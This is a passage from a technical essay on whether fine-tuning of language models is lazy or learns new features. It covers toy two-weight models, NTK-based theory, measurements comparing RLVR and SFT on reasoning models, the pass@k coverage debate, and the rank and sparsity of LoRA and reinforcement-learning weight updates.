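Lack of feature learning may explain only part of the drop. The lazy networks got only 61.0% and 55.0% right even on their training images, partly because the linearised problem was hard to optimise. Other methods with fixed features reached 82.3% and 84.2%. More importantly for fine-tuning, these lazy networks had only random features to reuse. A base model has already learned features from a huge amount of text, which give lazy training a much better starting point.

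### One model can be in both regimes

We can represent a pre-trained model by adding a second product:

f(x₁, x₂) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

Suppose pre-training leaves a₁ and b₁ at 10 and a₂ and b₂ at 0.1, so the model has a strong feature for x₁ and almost none for x₂. Raising a₁b₁ by 1 is lazy because its part of the kernel only goes from 200 to 202, but raising a₂b₂ by 1 requires feature learning because its part goes from 0.02 to 2.02. Whether a model fine-tunes lazily therefore depends on what it has to learn.

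Learning the second feature also changes how similar inputs are under the kernel. Before training, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, on a scale where 1 means identical, so almost any correction on one carries over to the other. After the second product has grown by 1, their similarity is 0.98, and it would reach zero if that product grew to 100. Doubling the kernel everywhere would leave these similarities unchanged, so the kernel's size alone is a poor sign of new features.

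When either feature could fit the data, training relies on the stronger one. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 1 in every training example and the output has to rise by 1. Gradient descent with small steps multiplies both products by the same factor, so the first product provides 99.99% of the rise. The model would fit the training data without error but barely learn about x₂, even if that was what the developer wanted it to learn.

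A product near zero does not always mean that the feature is missing. Take a = 10 and b = 0, so that the model computes the feature strongly but the output ignores it. To raise the product to 1, training moves b to about 0.1 and hardly touches a, and the kernel goes from 100 to 100.02. This is lazier than either earlier case. The general rule follows from the fact that gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. For a product p, the kernel is

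√(4p² + (a² − b²)²)

The kernel barely changes while p is small compared with the gap between a² and b², and grows in proportion to p once p is much larger than that gap. A task therefore needs feature learning only if both weights start small relative to the change the task requires.

Before safety tuning, a base model might already compute whether a request is harmful without using the result to decide how to reply. Chen and colleagues fitted a new output layer to LLaMA-2, which is close to this case because only the equivalent of b changed. Learning a meaningless code, like the one in Yifan Zhou's experiment, is more likely to require a feature that the base model lacks.

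Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, derived a similar rule for wide two-layer linear networks with random starting weights. The rule applies to each of the network's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds along separate input directions. A singular value is lazy until it exceeds the variance of the starting weights times the width, and then it becomes active.

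In their networks the weak directions are the lazy ones. This is consistent with the two-product model because a wide random network has many sizeable weights behind every direction, even one along which they cancel out. Such a direction is like the case with a = 10 and b = 0, whereas the pair that starts at 0.1 has no large weight.

Tu and colleagues simulated a network recovering a pattern with five true directions from noisy data. The five matching singular values grew faster as they crossed the threshold, so the network fitted those directions before the noise. If every direction stays lazy, the network learns signal and noise at the same rate and fails to recover the pattern. Feature learning helps here because it favours a few strong directions over many weak ones.

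### What theory predicts after pre-training

Theories of fine-tuning often use diagonal linear networks, which place many of these products side by side, one for each input. When such a network has fewer training examples than inputs, many settings of its coefficients fit the data perfectly. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out which of these settings gradient descent selects. It behaves as if it were minimising a penalty on the coefficients, and the form of the penalty depends on pre-training and on the scale of the weights:

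| Regime | Implicit penalty on the new coefficients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learning, independent of pre-training | Sum of absolute values | Learns a small set of features as if from scratch |
| Lazy, dependent on pre-training | Sum of squares, each divided by the feature's strength after pre-training | Reuses old features with little adaptation |
| Lazy, independent of pre-training | Sum of squares | Spreads the change widely and gains nothing from pre-training |
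| Feature learning, dependent on pre-training | Between the first two | Reuses old features and selects among them |

Anguita and colleagues proved that no setting maximizes both feature reuse and the preference for few features. A possible reason comes from the two-weight model, in which a large pre-trained weight makes a feature easy to reuse but also keeps training lazy, and lazy training tends to spread a change over every feature that could help.

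The penalty on inputs that weren't used in pre-training can't depend on what pre-training learned. The same network can therefore be lazy along the inputs it used in pre-training and learn features along the others, as in the two-product model.

The regime also depends on choices made before pre-training starts. In the theory, making the early-layer weights smaller relative to the later ones lets a network keep adapting its features during fine-tuning. Anguita and colleagues tested this on ResNets pre-trained on 98 image classes and fine-tuned on two others. Networks with smaller early-layer weights generalised better, although accuracy did not improve steadily as those weights shrank. After fine-tuning, these networks' representations used fewer dimensions and stayed mostly within the dimensions from pre-training.

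This theory is harder to apply to language models because Anguita and colleagues reset the network's output to zero before fine-tuning and keep only the hidden features, whereas a base model keeps its outputs. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) removes the reset. Its task depends on s of d possible inputs, and pre-training has already found all but m of those s, with the correct signs and no irrelevant inputs.

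If the data contain no noise, fine-tuning needs a number of examples of the order of

s + m · log d

Without pre-training, the number of examples needed is on the order of s · log(d/s). The logarithmic factor comes from searching for the relevant inputs, and after pre-training it applies only to the missing ones. With a million inputs, 100 of them relevant and 5 missing, the formulas give about 170 examples with pre-training and 920 without, ignoring constants. A task that mostly uses existing features can therefore need little data even though it requires some feature learning.

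The implicit penalty in this theory is zero for an inherited feature that keeps its sign, however much its strength changes. Starting with a feature of the wrong sign is worse than starting without the feature, because training has to push its coefficient through zero, which takes twice as long as switching on a new feature under a gradient of the same size.

Declèves and colleagues also studied noisy data and proved that, under certain conditions, training recovers every relevant feature before it adds a new irrelevant one. If training stops at that point, though, features from pre-training that are irrelevant to the new task may remain.

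### A fixed kernel can hold rich features

Lazy fine-tuning may still make substantial changes to a model's behavior. The kernel is fixed at the values it has when fine-tuning begins, and those values may already reflect a great deal learned in pre-training.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, made this precise. They used infinitely wide networks whose output scale allows feature learning, and controlled separately how much of it happened in pre-training and in fine-tuning. In the simplest version, a linear network learns one task from unlimited data, then freezes its kernel and learns a second task from limited data. Pre-training adds a spike to the kernel along the direction that mattered for the first task, and the spike's height, χ, grows with the amount of feature learning. If both tasks depend on the same direction,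 the test error after lazy fine-tuning is

(1 − ν) / (1 + χν)²

where ν is the number of fine-tuning examples per input dimension. With one example for every ten dimensions and no pre-training, the error is 0.9. A spike of height 10 reduces it to 0.225. If the two directions have an alignment of only 0.5, the error is about 0.73, and if they are unrelated, the spike gives no benefit. The kernel stays frozen in every case, so the whole gain comes from features that the network learned earlier.

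Pre-training can also leave a bad kernel. When the first task has little data, the kernel picks up spikes from random noise, so training from scratch may work better. With extremely strong feature learning, the kernel collapses to a single direction. The error at an alignment of 0.5 then stays at 0.75 even with ample data for both tasks, because lazy training can't recover a direction that the kernel no longer contains.

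Feature learning on the second task often works better when the first task had little data. In Lauditi and colleagues' experiments with small nonlinear networks, stronger feature learning sped up early progress on the second task but caused more forgetting of the first. Lazy fine-tuning leaves the features from the first task in place.

A separate objection is that features move even in the lazy regime. Jacot and colleagues noted that as a network widens, each hidden unit changes less, but the combined change remains significant. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured these changes in very wide networks trained on text. With 10,000 units in each hidden layer, the last hidden layer moved a total distance of 4.9, while the largest change in any one unit averaged about 0.10. With 30,000 units, the figures were 10.6 and 0.14. St-Arnaud and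 colleagues argue that a strict division between lazy training and feature learning may be too simple.

However, the total distance depends heavily on the number of units. The movement divided by the square root of the width is about 0.05 in the first network and 0.06 in the second. In the sum of 10,000 products, for example, the hidden layer moves a total distance of about 0.5, which would be the same at any width, but the layer has a length of about 100. This change of half a percent is enough to produce the new output without noticeably changing how the network represents its inputs. St-Arnaud and colleagues are right that the layer moves, but movement on this scale is compatible with reusing old features.

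### A penalty that keeps training near its linear approximation

None of these theories guarantees that fine-tuning a real language model will be lazy. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, looked for a way to enforce it. They add a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ/2 times the squared distance between the current weights and the starting weights. They then prove a limit on how far the model's outputs can drift from those of the linearised model. After training for time t,

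gap ≤ b · (t − (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ)

b = 2L²R · (4MR/λ + 1)

R is the size of the initial error, L limits how fast the outputs change as the weights move, and M limits how fast the gradients change. A stronger penalty, a smaller initial error, or a smoother model makes b smaller.

The proof of the guarantee covers only squared error and plain gradient descent, while language models usually train on cross-entropy with more complex optimisers. Cross-entropy can keep falling as the logits grow without limit, and Tu and colleagues list early stopping among the conditions for lazy training with that loss.

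The bound also loosens as training continues. The penalty keeps the weights within a fixed distance, 2LR/λ, of their starting values, but the second term inside the brackets levels off at 1/λ while t keeps growing. After a long run, the bound on the gap is therefore roughly b · t, which may be too large to be useful. Even an extremely strong penalty can't reduce b below 2L²R. The real gap may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

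Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains only a low-rank update to each chosen weight matrix. When the model was trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the gap was 1.47 without the penalty and 1.06 with the strongest one, λ = 50. When it was trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the gap rose from 2.79 without the penalty to 3.40 with a weak one, then fell to 1.71 with the strongest. The weak penalty had kept the weights closer to their starting values, so distance alone didn't determine how linear the training was.

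Moderate penalties had little effect on accuracy, but the strongest lowered it from 79.7% to 74.6% on the grammar task and from 91.6% to 89.3% on the reviews. The two-product model suggests one possible reason. With the same loss and λ = 50, training raises the strong product by 0.89, out of a target increase of 1, but raises the weak product by less than 0.001. The penalty keeps training lazy, but for the weak product it does so by preventing the model from learning the feature.

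## Which kinds of fine-tuning are lazy when measured?

In theory, fine-tuning can fall into either regime, so only measurement can show which one applies to real models. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested RoBERTa-base, a model that predicts missing words, on 14 classification tasks, each rewritten as a fill-in-the-blank problem. For sentiment, they gave the model a review followed by "It was" and a blank, and compared its scores for "great" and "terrible".

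They then solved each task in two ways. One was to fine-tune the whole network on 16 or 64 examples per label. The other never updated the network. Instead, they computed its gradient on each example, built the NTK from those gradients, and fitted a classifier to this fixed kernel. If fine-tuning is lazy, the two methods should do about equally well. With 64 examples per label, some of the average accuracies were:

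| Task | Fine-tuning | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Sentiment of customer reviews (CR) | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Topic of a news story (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Malladi and colleagues report that the kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. This shows that the starting gradients hold enough information for the task, but fine-tuning might still reach its answers by another route. They therefore checked the fine-tuning run itself. To pass, the linearised model, given the fine-tuned weights, had to recover at least half of the improvement, and the average relative change in the kernel had to stay below 2. Eight tasks passed consistently.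 The researchers set these thresholds by hand, and the second is generous, because a kernel whose entries had all doubled would have a relative change of only 1.

When the researchers dropped the prompt and trained a new output layer instead, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning grew to as much as 16 points on tasks where it had been about 3. They proved a result that may explain this. If wider pre-trained models make ever smaller errors on a task before any fine-tuning, then under some technical conditions fine-tuning becomes lazy as width grows. This agrees with Chizat and colleagues' test, in which a shorter distance to the target makes training lazier. A good prompt shortens that distance by making the task look like pre-training.

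Malladi and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor prompts. The TREC prompt was just a colon, and for the two implication tasks in the table, joining the sentences with "Maybe" produced ungrammatical text. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The kernel learned to solve two other sentence-pair tasks on which the pre-trained model performed close to chance, but it fell short on MNLI and SNLI, where the model started well above chance.

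Whether fine-tuning is lazy also depends on how the developer trains the model. The fixed kernel solved the news-topic task, but fine-tuning on that task with Adam, a common optimiser, was not lazy. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have kept the run lazy, but a larger one gave the best accuracy. Their kernel for Adam covers only early training, and they cite a proof that no kernel can describe later training when batches are large.

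### Three tests on reasoning models

Training a model to classify a sentence with one word is very different from training an assistant. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured laziness in publicly released models that write long solutions to math and coding problems. Four of the models were trained with RLVR and two with SFT.

The first test measures the KL divergence between each tuned model and its linear approximation. To build the approximation, the researchers extrapolate the starting model's logits linearly to the tuned weights and convert the result to probabilities.

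| Starting model | Tuned model | Training | KL divergence | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RLVR, mathematics | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | RLVR, code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR, mathematics | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | RLVR, mathematics | 0.052 | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT, mixed | 12.7 | 2.8% |
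| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT, mathematics and code | 17.9 | 69.5% |

The gap between the two groups is very large. A model that gave every token in a 150,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 11.9 nats from any tuned model, so the linearised SFT models were worse than uniform guessing at predicting what the real SFT models would write. When a linear approximation is this far off, the difference between 12.7 and 17.9 nats probably means little. The log-probabilities of individual tokens follow the same pattern. They match closely between the real and linearised RLVR models but correlate little or not at all for SFT.

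The cleanest comparison is between two models trained from Qwen3-8B-Base. The RLVR model scored 0.042 and the SFT model scored 17.9, a gap that a difference between base models can't explain.

The low RLVR figures are harder to interpret, because a small divergence could mean either that the linear approximation captures what training changed or that training changed most next-token predictions very little. Malladi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by measuring how much of the improvement the linearised model recovered, but Nguyen and colleagues report no comparable figure. Small divergences also add up over a long answer. If an average of 0.042 nats per token held along the tuned model's own answers, it would total 42 nats over 1,000 tokens, enough for the two models to favour quite different solutions. Testing the linearised models on a mathematics exam would help to settle how much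 of the improvement they recover.

In the second test, the researchers record the activations of the starting and tuned models at each layer. They find the subspace in which each model's activations vary most, and measure the average angle between the two subspaces. The angle is zero if the subspaces are the same and 90 degrees if they share no directions. The researchers also measure changes in how strongly the activations vary. The angles were consistently small after RLVR and much larger after SFT.

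This test is most sensitive to the directions with the most variation. A new feature that responds to a rare kind of input could strongly affect behaviour without rotating the main subspace. Yifan Zhou's layer-swapping experiments are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

The third test measures the kernel directly. Nguyen and colleagues computed the NTK on 256 examples for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before and after training, and measured the relative change for each pair of examples. After RLVR, the changes clustered tightly around zero, which suggests that training left the features alone, at least on these examples. After SFT, the changes were much larger and more varied, but this is weaker evidence of new features because the kernel may only have grown.

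The table also shows that the share of unchanged weights is a poor measure of laziness. Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT kept 69.5% of its starting weights but was the furthest from linear, while DeepCoder kept only 45.5% and stayed close to linear. Laziness depends on how far the changed weights move and how strongly the output curves along the way, and the share of unchanged weights measures neither.

### What the comparison leaves out

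The SFT and RLVR runs in this table differ in their training data as well as their training method. The SFT models trained on long reasoning traces that differ greatly from what their starting models would have written, while RLVR trains a model on its own answers, which already have a reasonable probability under that model. The SFT runs therefore had to change their models more, which made them less likely to be lazy on the κ test, whatever the training method. For this reason, the table doesn't show that SFT always learns features or that reinforcement learning never does.

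Some SFT stays much closer to linear. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa without a penalty and measured a KL divergence between the fine-tuned and linearised versions of 0.21 on their grammar task and 0.54 on film reviews. We can't compare these figures directly with those for the reasoning models, because RoBERTa chose between two labels instead of many thousands of tokens, and the researchers trained the linearised version separately instead of extrapolating linearly to the tuned weights. Still, the results show that SFT isn't always in the same regime.

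Two of the four RLVR runs, DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, started from DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the two SFT models in the table. Their post-training as a whole therefore included an SFT step that was far from lazy, followed by an RLVR step that looks lazy. The small change measured during RLVR doesn't include how far the starting model had already moved from its base.

None of the six models is a test of safety tuning. A literature search found no study that ran these tests on DPO, other preference training or refusal training. Several papers on preference training assume the linear approximation instead of testing it. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, use it to explain why DPO changes few weights, and acknowledge that it may not hold throughout the training of a large model. Their main theorem describes the direction of the update after unlimited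 training, assuming that some set of weights in the linearised model satisfies every preference pair. Under that assumption, the weights keep growing as long as training continues, so the theorem applies far from the starting weights, where the approximation is hardest to defend.

*ActiveDPO* (2025), a method for reducing the data DPO needs, relies on a constant kernel. It concedes that part of the theory has no general proof for transformers and cites Malladi and colleagues as empirical support. That evidence comes from one small model filling in single words, and six of the 14 tasks did not consistently pass the tests for laziness.

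Another approach is to linearise DPO and see what it can learn. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, training one update for helpfulness and another for verbosity on 6,000 preference pairs each. Across most combinations of the two updates, the linearised version gave more helpful answers than ordinary DPO at similar or lower verbosity. The starting model's gradients therefore contained enough information to learn both preferences. As with the kernel's success on film reviews, this doesn't show that ordinary DPO learns them the same way.

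Erdogan also found that ordinary DPO became unstable when one update was scaled up to five times its trained size, and in some cases helpfulness collapsed, while the linearised version changed smoothly. This suggests that the ordinary model is clearly nonlinear at that distance, although training never moved it that far.

Refusal training may well be lazier than training on reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues needed only a new output layer to get refusals of plainly harmful questions. The logits are exactly linear in that layer's weights, so a model can learn these refusals lazily. No one has measured whether developers' own safety tuning works this way, or whether lazy training would be enough for less obviously harmful requests.

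### Does reinforcement learning make new problems solvable?

Even a perfectly lazy run could add abilities, so researchers have also looked at behaviour. Like Wu and colleagues in *The Invisible Leash*, they count the problems that a model solves within k attempts before and after RLVR. They call the share it solves pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

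*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RLVR version at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

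A made-up example with two problems shows how average pass@1 can rise while average pass@128 falls. Suppose the starting model solves the first problem on 50% of attempts and the second on 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to about 48%. But average pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%, because the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 128 attempts drops from 92% to 12%.

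If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the reweighting formula for KL-penalised reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every problem. Success rates could then only rise, which would also raise pass@k for every k. The loss of coverage must therefore come from how training works in practice. Adding a small KL penalty did not fix it in Yue and colleagues' experiments, where pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 became much lower.

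One possible cause is that an update on one problem affects the model's answers to others. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the kernel into a part that depends on the similarity of the final features and a part that depends on their gradients. Final features tend to point in similar directions even for unrelated texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When a sampled answer earns a positive reward, the feature-similarity part therefore raises the probability of its tokens in other contexts too, which makes the model more confident and its answers less varied. The analysis covers one training step at a time, so it doesn't require the kernel to stay fixed.

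Lost variety explains only some of the drop in coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of an RLVR model until its outputs were as random as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

They also argue that the base model already had the reasoning found in RLVR answers. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They then found that the base model gave RLVR answers about as much probability as its own more likely answers. This second check is less convincing than the first because it used only two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model.

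Distillation, by contrast, trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed well above its base model on the pass@k curve. A smaller model from the same family, DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was one of the two SFT models that were far from linear. Distillation therefore widened coverage and changed features, while RLVR did neither. This suggests a link between coverage and feature change, but distillation also brings in information from a larger model, which could widen coverage whether or not the training is lazy.

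### Replies from longer training and harder tasks

Several groups dispute the claim that RLVR can't add abilities. ProRL, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), extended training well beyond the usual length. Nguyen and colleagues report that it widened coverage on synthetic reasoning tasks, in areas where the base model started out weak. They also cite Sun and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning developed new strategies on extremely hard tasks, sometimes after a long delay.

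*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. Because the method combines distillation with reinforcement learning, the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

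Nguyen and colleagues propose that the two sides disagree because they test different problems. A model that starts with features useful for easy problems improves on those problems first, and improves on harder ones only if training lasts long enough to change its features. They call this primacy bias, meaning that early learning hinders later learning.

They first tested the idea on handwritten digits, where they could control pre-training. They made some digits rarer than others. With ten classes, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained the network with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct classifications. Coverage shrank when this training started from the pre-trained network but not when it started from random weights. Training on rare digits helped at first, then hurt as errors on the common ones rose. The more uneven the pre-training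 data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits and the worse its starting kernel matched their labels.

For language models, the researchers sorted training problems from the MATH dataset by how often a model solved them after an initial RLVR run, and discarded those it never solved. They then trained fresh copies of the starting model for 512 steps on the easy problems, the hard ones or the full dataset. The results for pass@128 were:

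| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, no further training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full dataset | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, no further training | 61.0% | 51.4% | 91.3% |
| Full dataset | 50.4% | 51.0% | 83.4% |
| Hard only | 57.8% | 51.6% | 89.1% |

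Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on hard problems extends coverage and training on easy ones shrinks it. The claim about easy problems is well supported for Qwen, the only model they trained on easy problems alone. The claim about hard problems rests on small differences. Training on hard problems raised Qwen's coverage by 1.1 points on one benchmark and by 0.2 points (about one question out of 500) on another, and lowered it on the third. Llama ended below the starting model on two of the three benchmarks after hard-only training. The researchers didn't repeat any run with a different random seed. A safer conclusion is that training on hard problems loses less coverage than training on the full dataset.

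The evidence for new abilities is better on problems that the starting model never solved. Pass@128 on these problems rose steadily during hard-only training, while training on the full dataset did not produce the same gains. Some of the successes may still be luck, because a model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and could easily solve it in the next 128. But such luck would not produce a steady rise during training.

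Longer training made the trade-off sharper. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only run from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@k fell and the model began to fail on easy problems it used to solve. The linear approximation also became less accurate. This fits the forgetting that Lauditi and colleagues saw in small networks with stronger feature learning. It could also explain why ProRL reached the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues, since a model that solves few problems at the start has little to forget, and new successes then dominate its score.

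Slow progress on hard problems may also have a simpler cause. GRPO, the algorithm in these runs, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of 16 answers to the same problem. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. At a 1% success rate, this happens in 85% of groups, even if the model's features could easily adapt. Nguyen and colleagues found smaller gradients on harder problems, which is consistent with both explanations. Sampling many more answers per problem would help distinguish the two explanations, since it would strengthen the learning signal without changing the starting kernel.

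## Does a low-rank or sparse update mean a shallow change?

Another way to judge how deep post-training goes is to examine the difference between the weights before and after it. Researchers usually look at the difference's rank, which is the number of independent directions along which it acts, and its sparsity, which is the share of weights that stay the same. Low rank and high sparsity both make an update look small, but neither implies the other. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, adding 0.001 to every entry changes all 16.8 million weights, but the change has rank one because all its rows are identical. Changing every diagonal entry and nothing else produces a change of rank 4,096, even though 99.98% of the weights stay the same.

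LoRA fixes the rank in advance. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + B · A

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so LoRA trains 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 values, about 0.8% of the number in the full matrix. Each row of A is a direction in the layer's input, and the matching column of B is a direction in its output. For each pair, LoRA takes the dot product of the input and the row, multiplies the column by it, and adds the result to the layer's output.

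An older result suggested that so few values might be enough. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned language models inside a randomly chosen subspace of the weights:

θ = θ₀ + P · z

Here z is a short list of trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the shortest length of z that reaches a chosen share of ordinary fine-tuning's performance. Training about 200 numbers was enough for a RoBERTa model to reach 90% of that performance at judging whether two sentences were paraphrases. Researchers still cite this work to argue that fine-tuning uses only a small fraction of a model's degrees of freedom, for example in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025).

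The result is more about how much information the update contains than about its rank. At 16 bits each, 200 numbers take up 3,200 bits, close to the length of the shortest programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found. But P spreads those numbers over every weight, so the change to each matrix is dense and will usually have full rank.

### Does LoRA find the same solution as full fine-tuning?

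LoRA matches full fine-tuning most easily in reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which even rank-one adapters could match full fine-tuning. A likely reason is that a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per answer, so 10,000 graded answers supply at most 10,000 bits. A rank-one update to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers.

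LoRA and full fine-tuning differ more when a model has to learn from examples. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) summarises a 2024 study of code and mathematics by Biderman and colleagues, in which models trained with low-rank LoRA usually learned less of the new subject than fully fine-tuned models but kept more of their earlier abilities.

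Even when LoRA and full fine-tuning score the same, they can change the weights in structurally different ways. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA adds strong pieces, which they call intruder dimensions, whose directions are nearly perpendicular to all the old ones. Full fine-tuning stays much closer to the original structure.

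Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the strongest piece of a pre-trained matrix has strength 5, and fine-tuning makes a change of total size 10, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. A rank-one change puts all of this into one piece of strength 10, which is stronger than any already in the matrix. If the change spreads evenly over 4,096 directions, each piece has a strength of only 10/√4,096, or about 0.16, too weak to stand out among the existing ones. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) derives the update strength at which intruders should appear in each layer. Across 18 adapters, its formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers. Full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold in every layer.

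*Beyond LoRA* (2026) notes that models with more intruder dimensions do worse on their pre-training task. This is compatible with LoRA forgetting less than full fine-tuning on average, because adapters can differ in how much they forget. Intruder dimensions are weak evidence of new features. They show that a layer now responds strongly to a direction it previously responded to only weakly, but earlier layers may have been computing a feature along that direction before fine-tuning.

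### Reinforcement learning changes few weights

Reinforcement learning barely changes most of a model's weights, even when developers train all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after this stage, across seven algorithms including DPO. The paper counted a weight as unchanged if its value moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. The changes were spread across nearly all layers. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained directly from a base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

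The main cause seems to be the training data. Some of the comparisons were:

| Training | Data close to the model's own output? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own accepted answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| DPO, after SFT on the same data | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO, without that SFT | No | 7.7% |
| Ordinary SFT | No | 6.8% |

SFT updates can therefore be sparse, and DPO updates can be dense. A KL penalty made little difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. These results fit the idea that training tends to be lazy when the target is nearby. But the runs come from different models, so the table doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of data.

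Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher on average than the originals, and every weight matched to within 0.0001. That tolerance is ten times the threshold for counting a weight as changed, so the match is less impressive if most weights moved by less than 0.0001 in the original runs.

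Although the updates were sparse, they had on average more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. This does not necessarily conflict with rank-one adapters doing as well as full training, because rank counts every direction with a nonzero strength, however weak. Rounding a rank-one update to a limited number of digits leaves small, scattered errors that can by themselves give it nearly full rank. An update can therefore have full rank even when almost all of its effect comes from one direction.

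### How number formats hide small changes

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two or three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so adding 0.00005 to a weight of 0.02 rounds back to the old value. Near 0.0002 it is about 0.000001, and the same addition moves the weight by about 50 steps. A small update is therefore more likely to change small weights than large ones.

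A fixed tolerance causes the opposite error. It counts a weight of 0.0002 as unchanged if it moves by 0.000008, even though the stored value is different. Zhu and colleagues used a test that scales with the size of the weight and found about half of the weights unchanged in both DeepScaleR and DeepCoder. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the fixed tolerance to models of the same names and found 77.4% and 70.3% unchanged. It also lists one SFT model with 60.4% of weights unchanged and one reinforcement-learning model with 46.5%, so sparsity does not reliably separate the two kinds of training.

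The recount affects an example from the previous section. Nguyen and colleagues report that 69.5% of weights did not change in the step from Qwen3-8B-Base to Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, which was very far from linear. Zhu and colleagues give 0.6% for that step and 69.5% for the reinforcement-learning step that followed. Nguyen and colleagues appear to have listed the figure for the wrong step, so this model is probably not an example of a sparse update that is far from linear.

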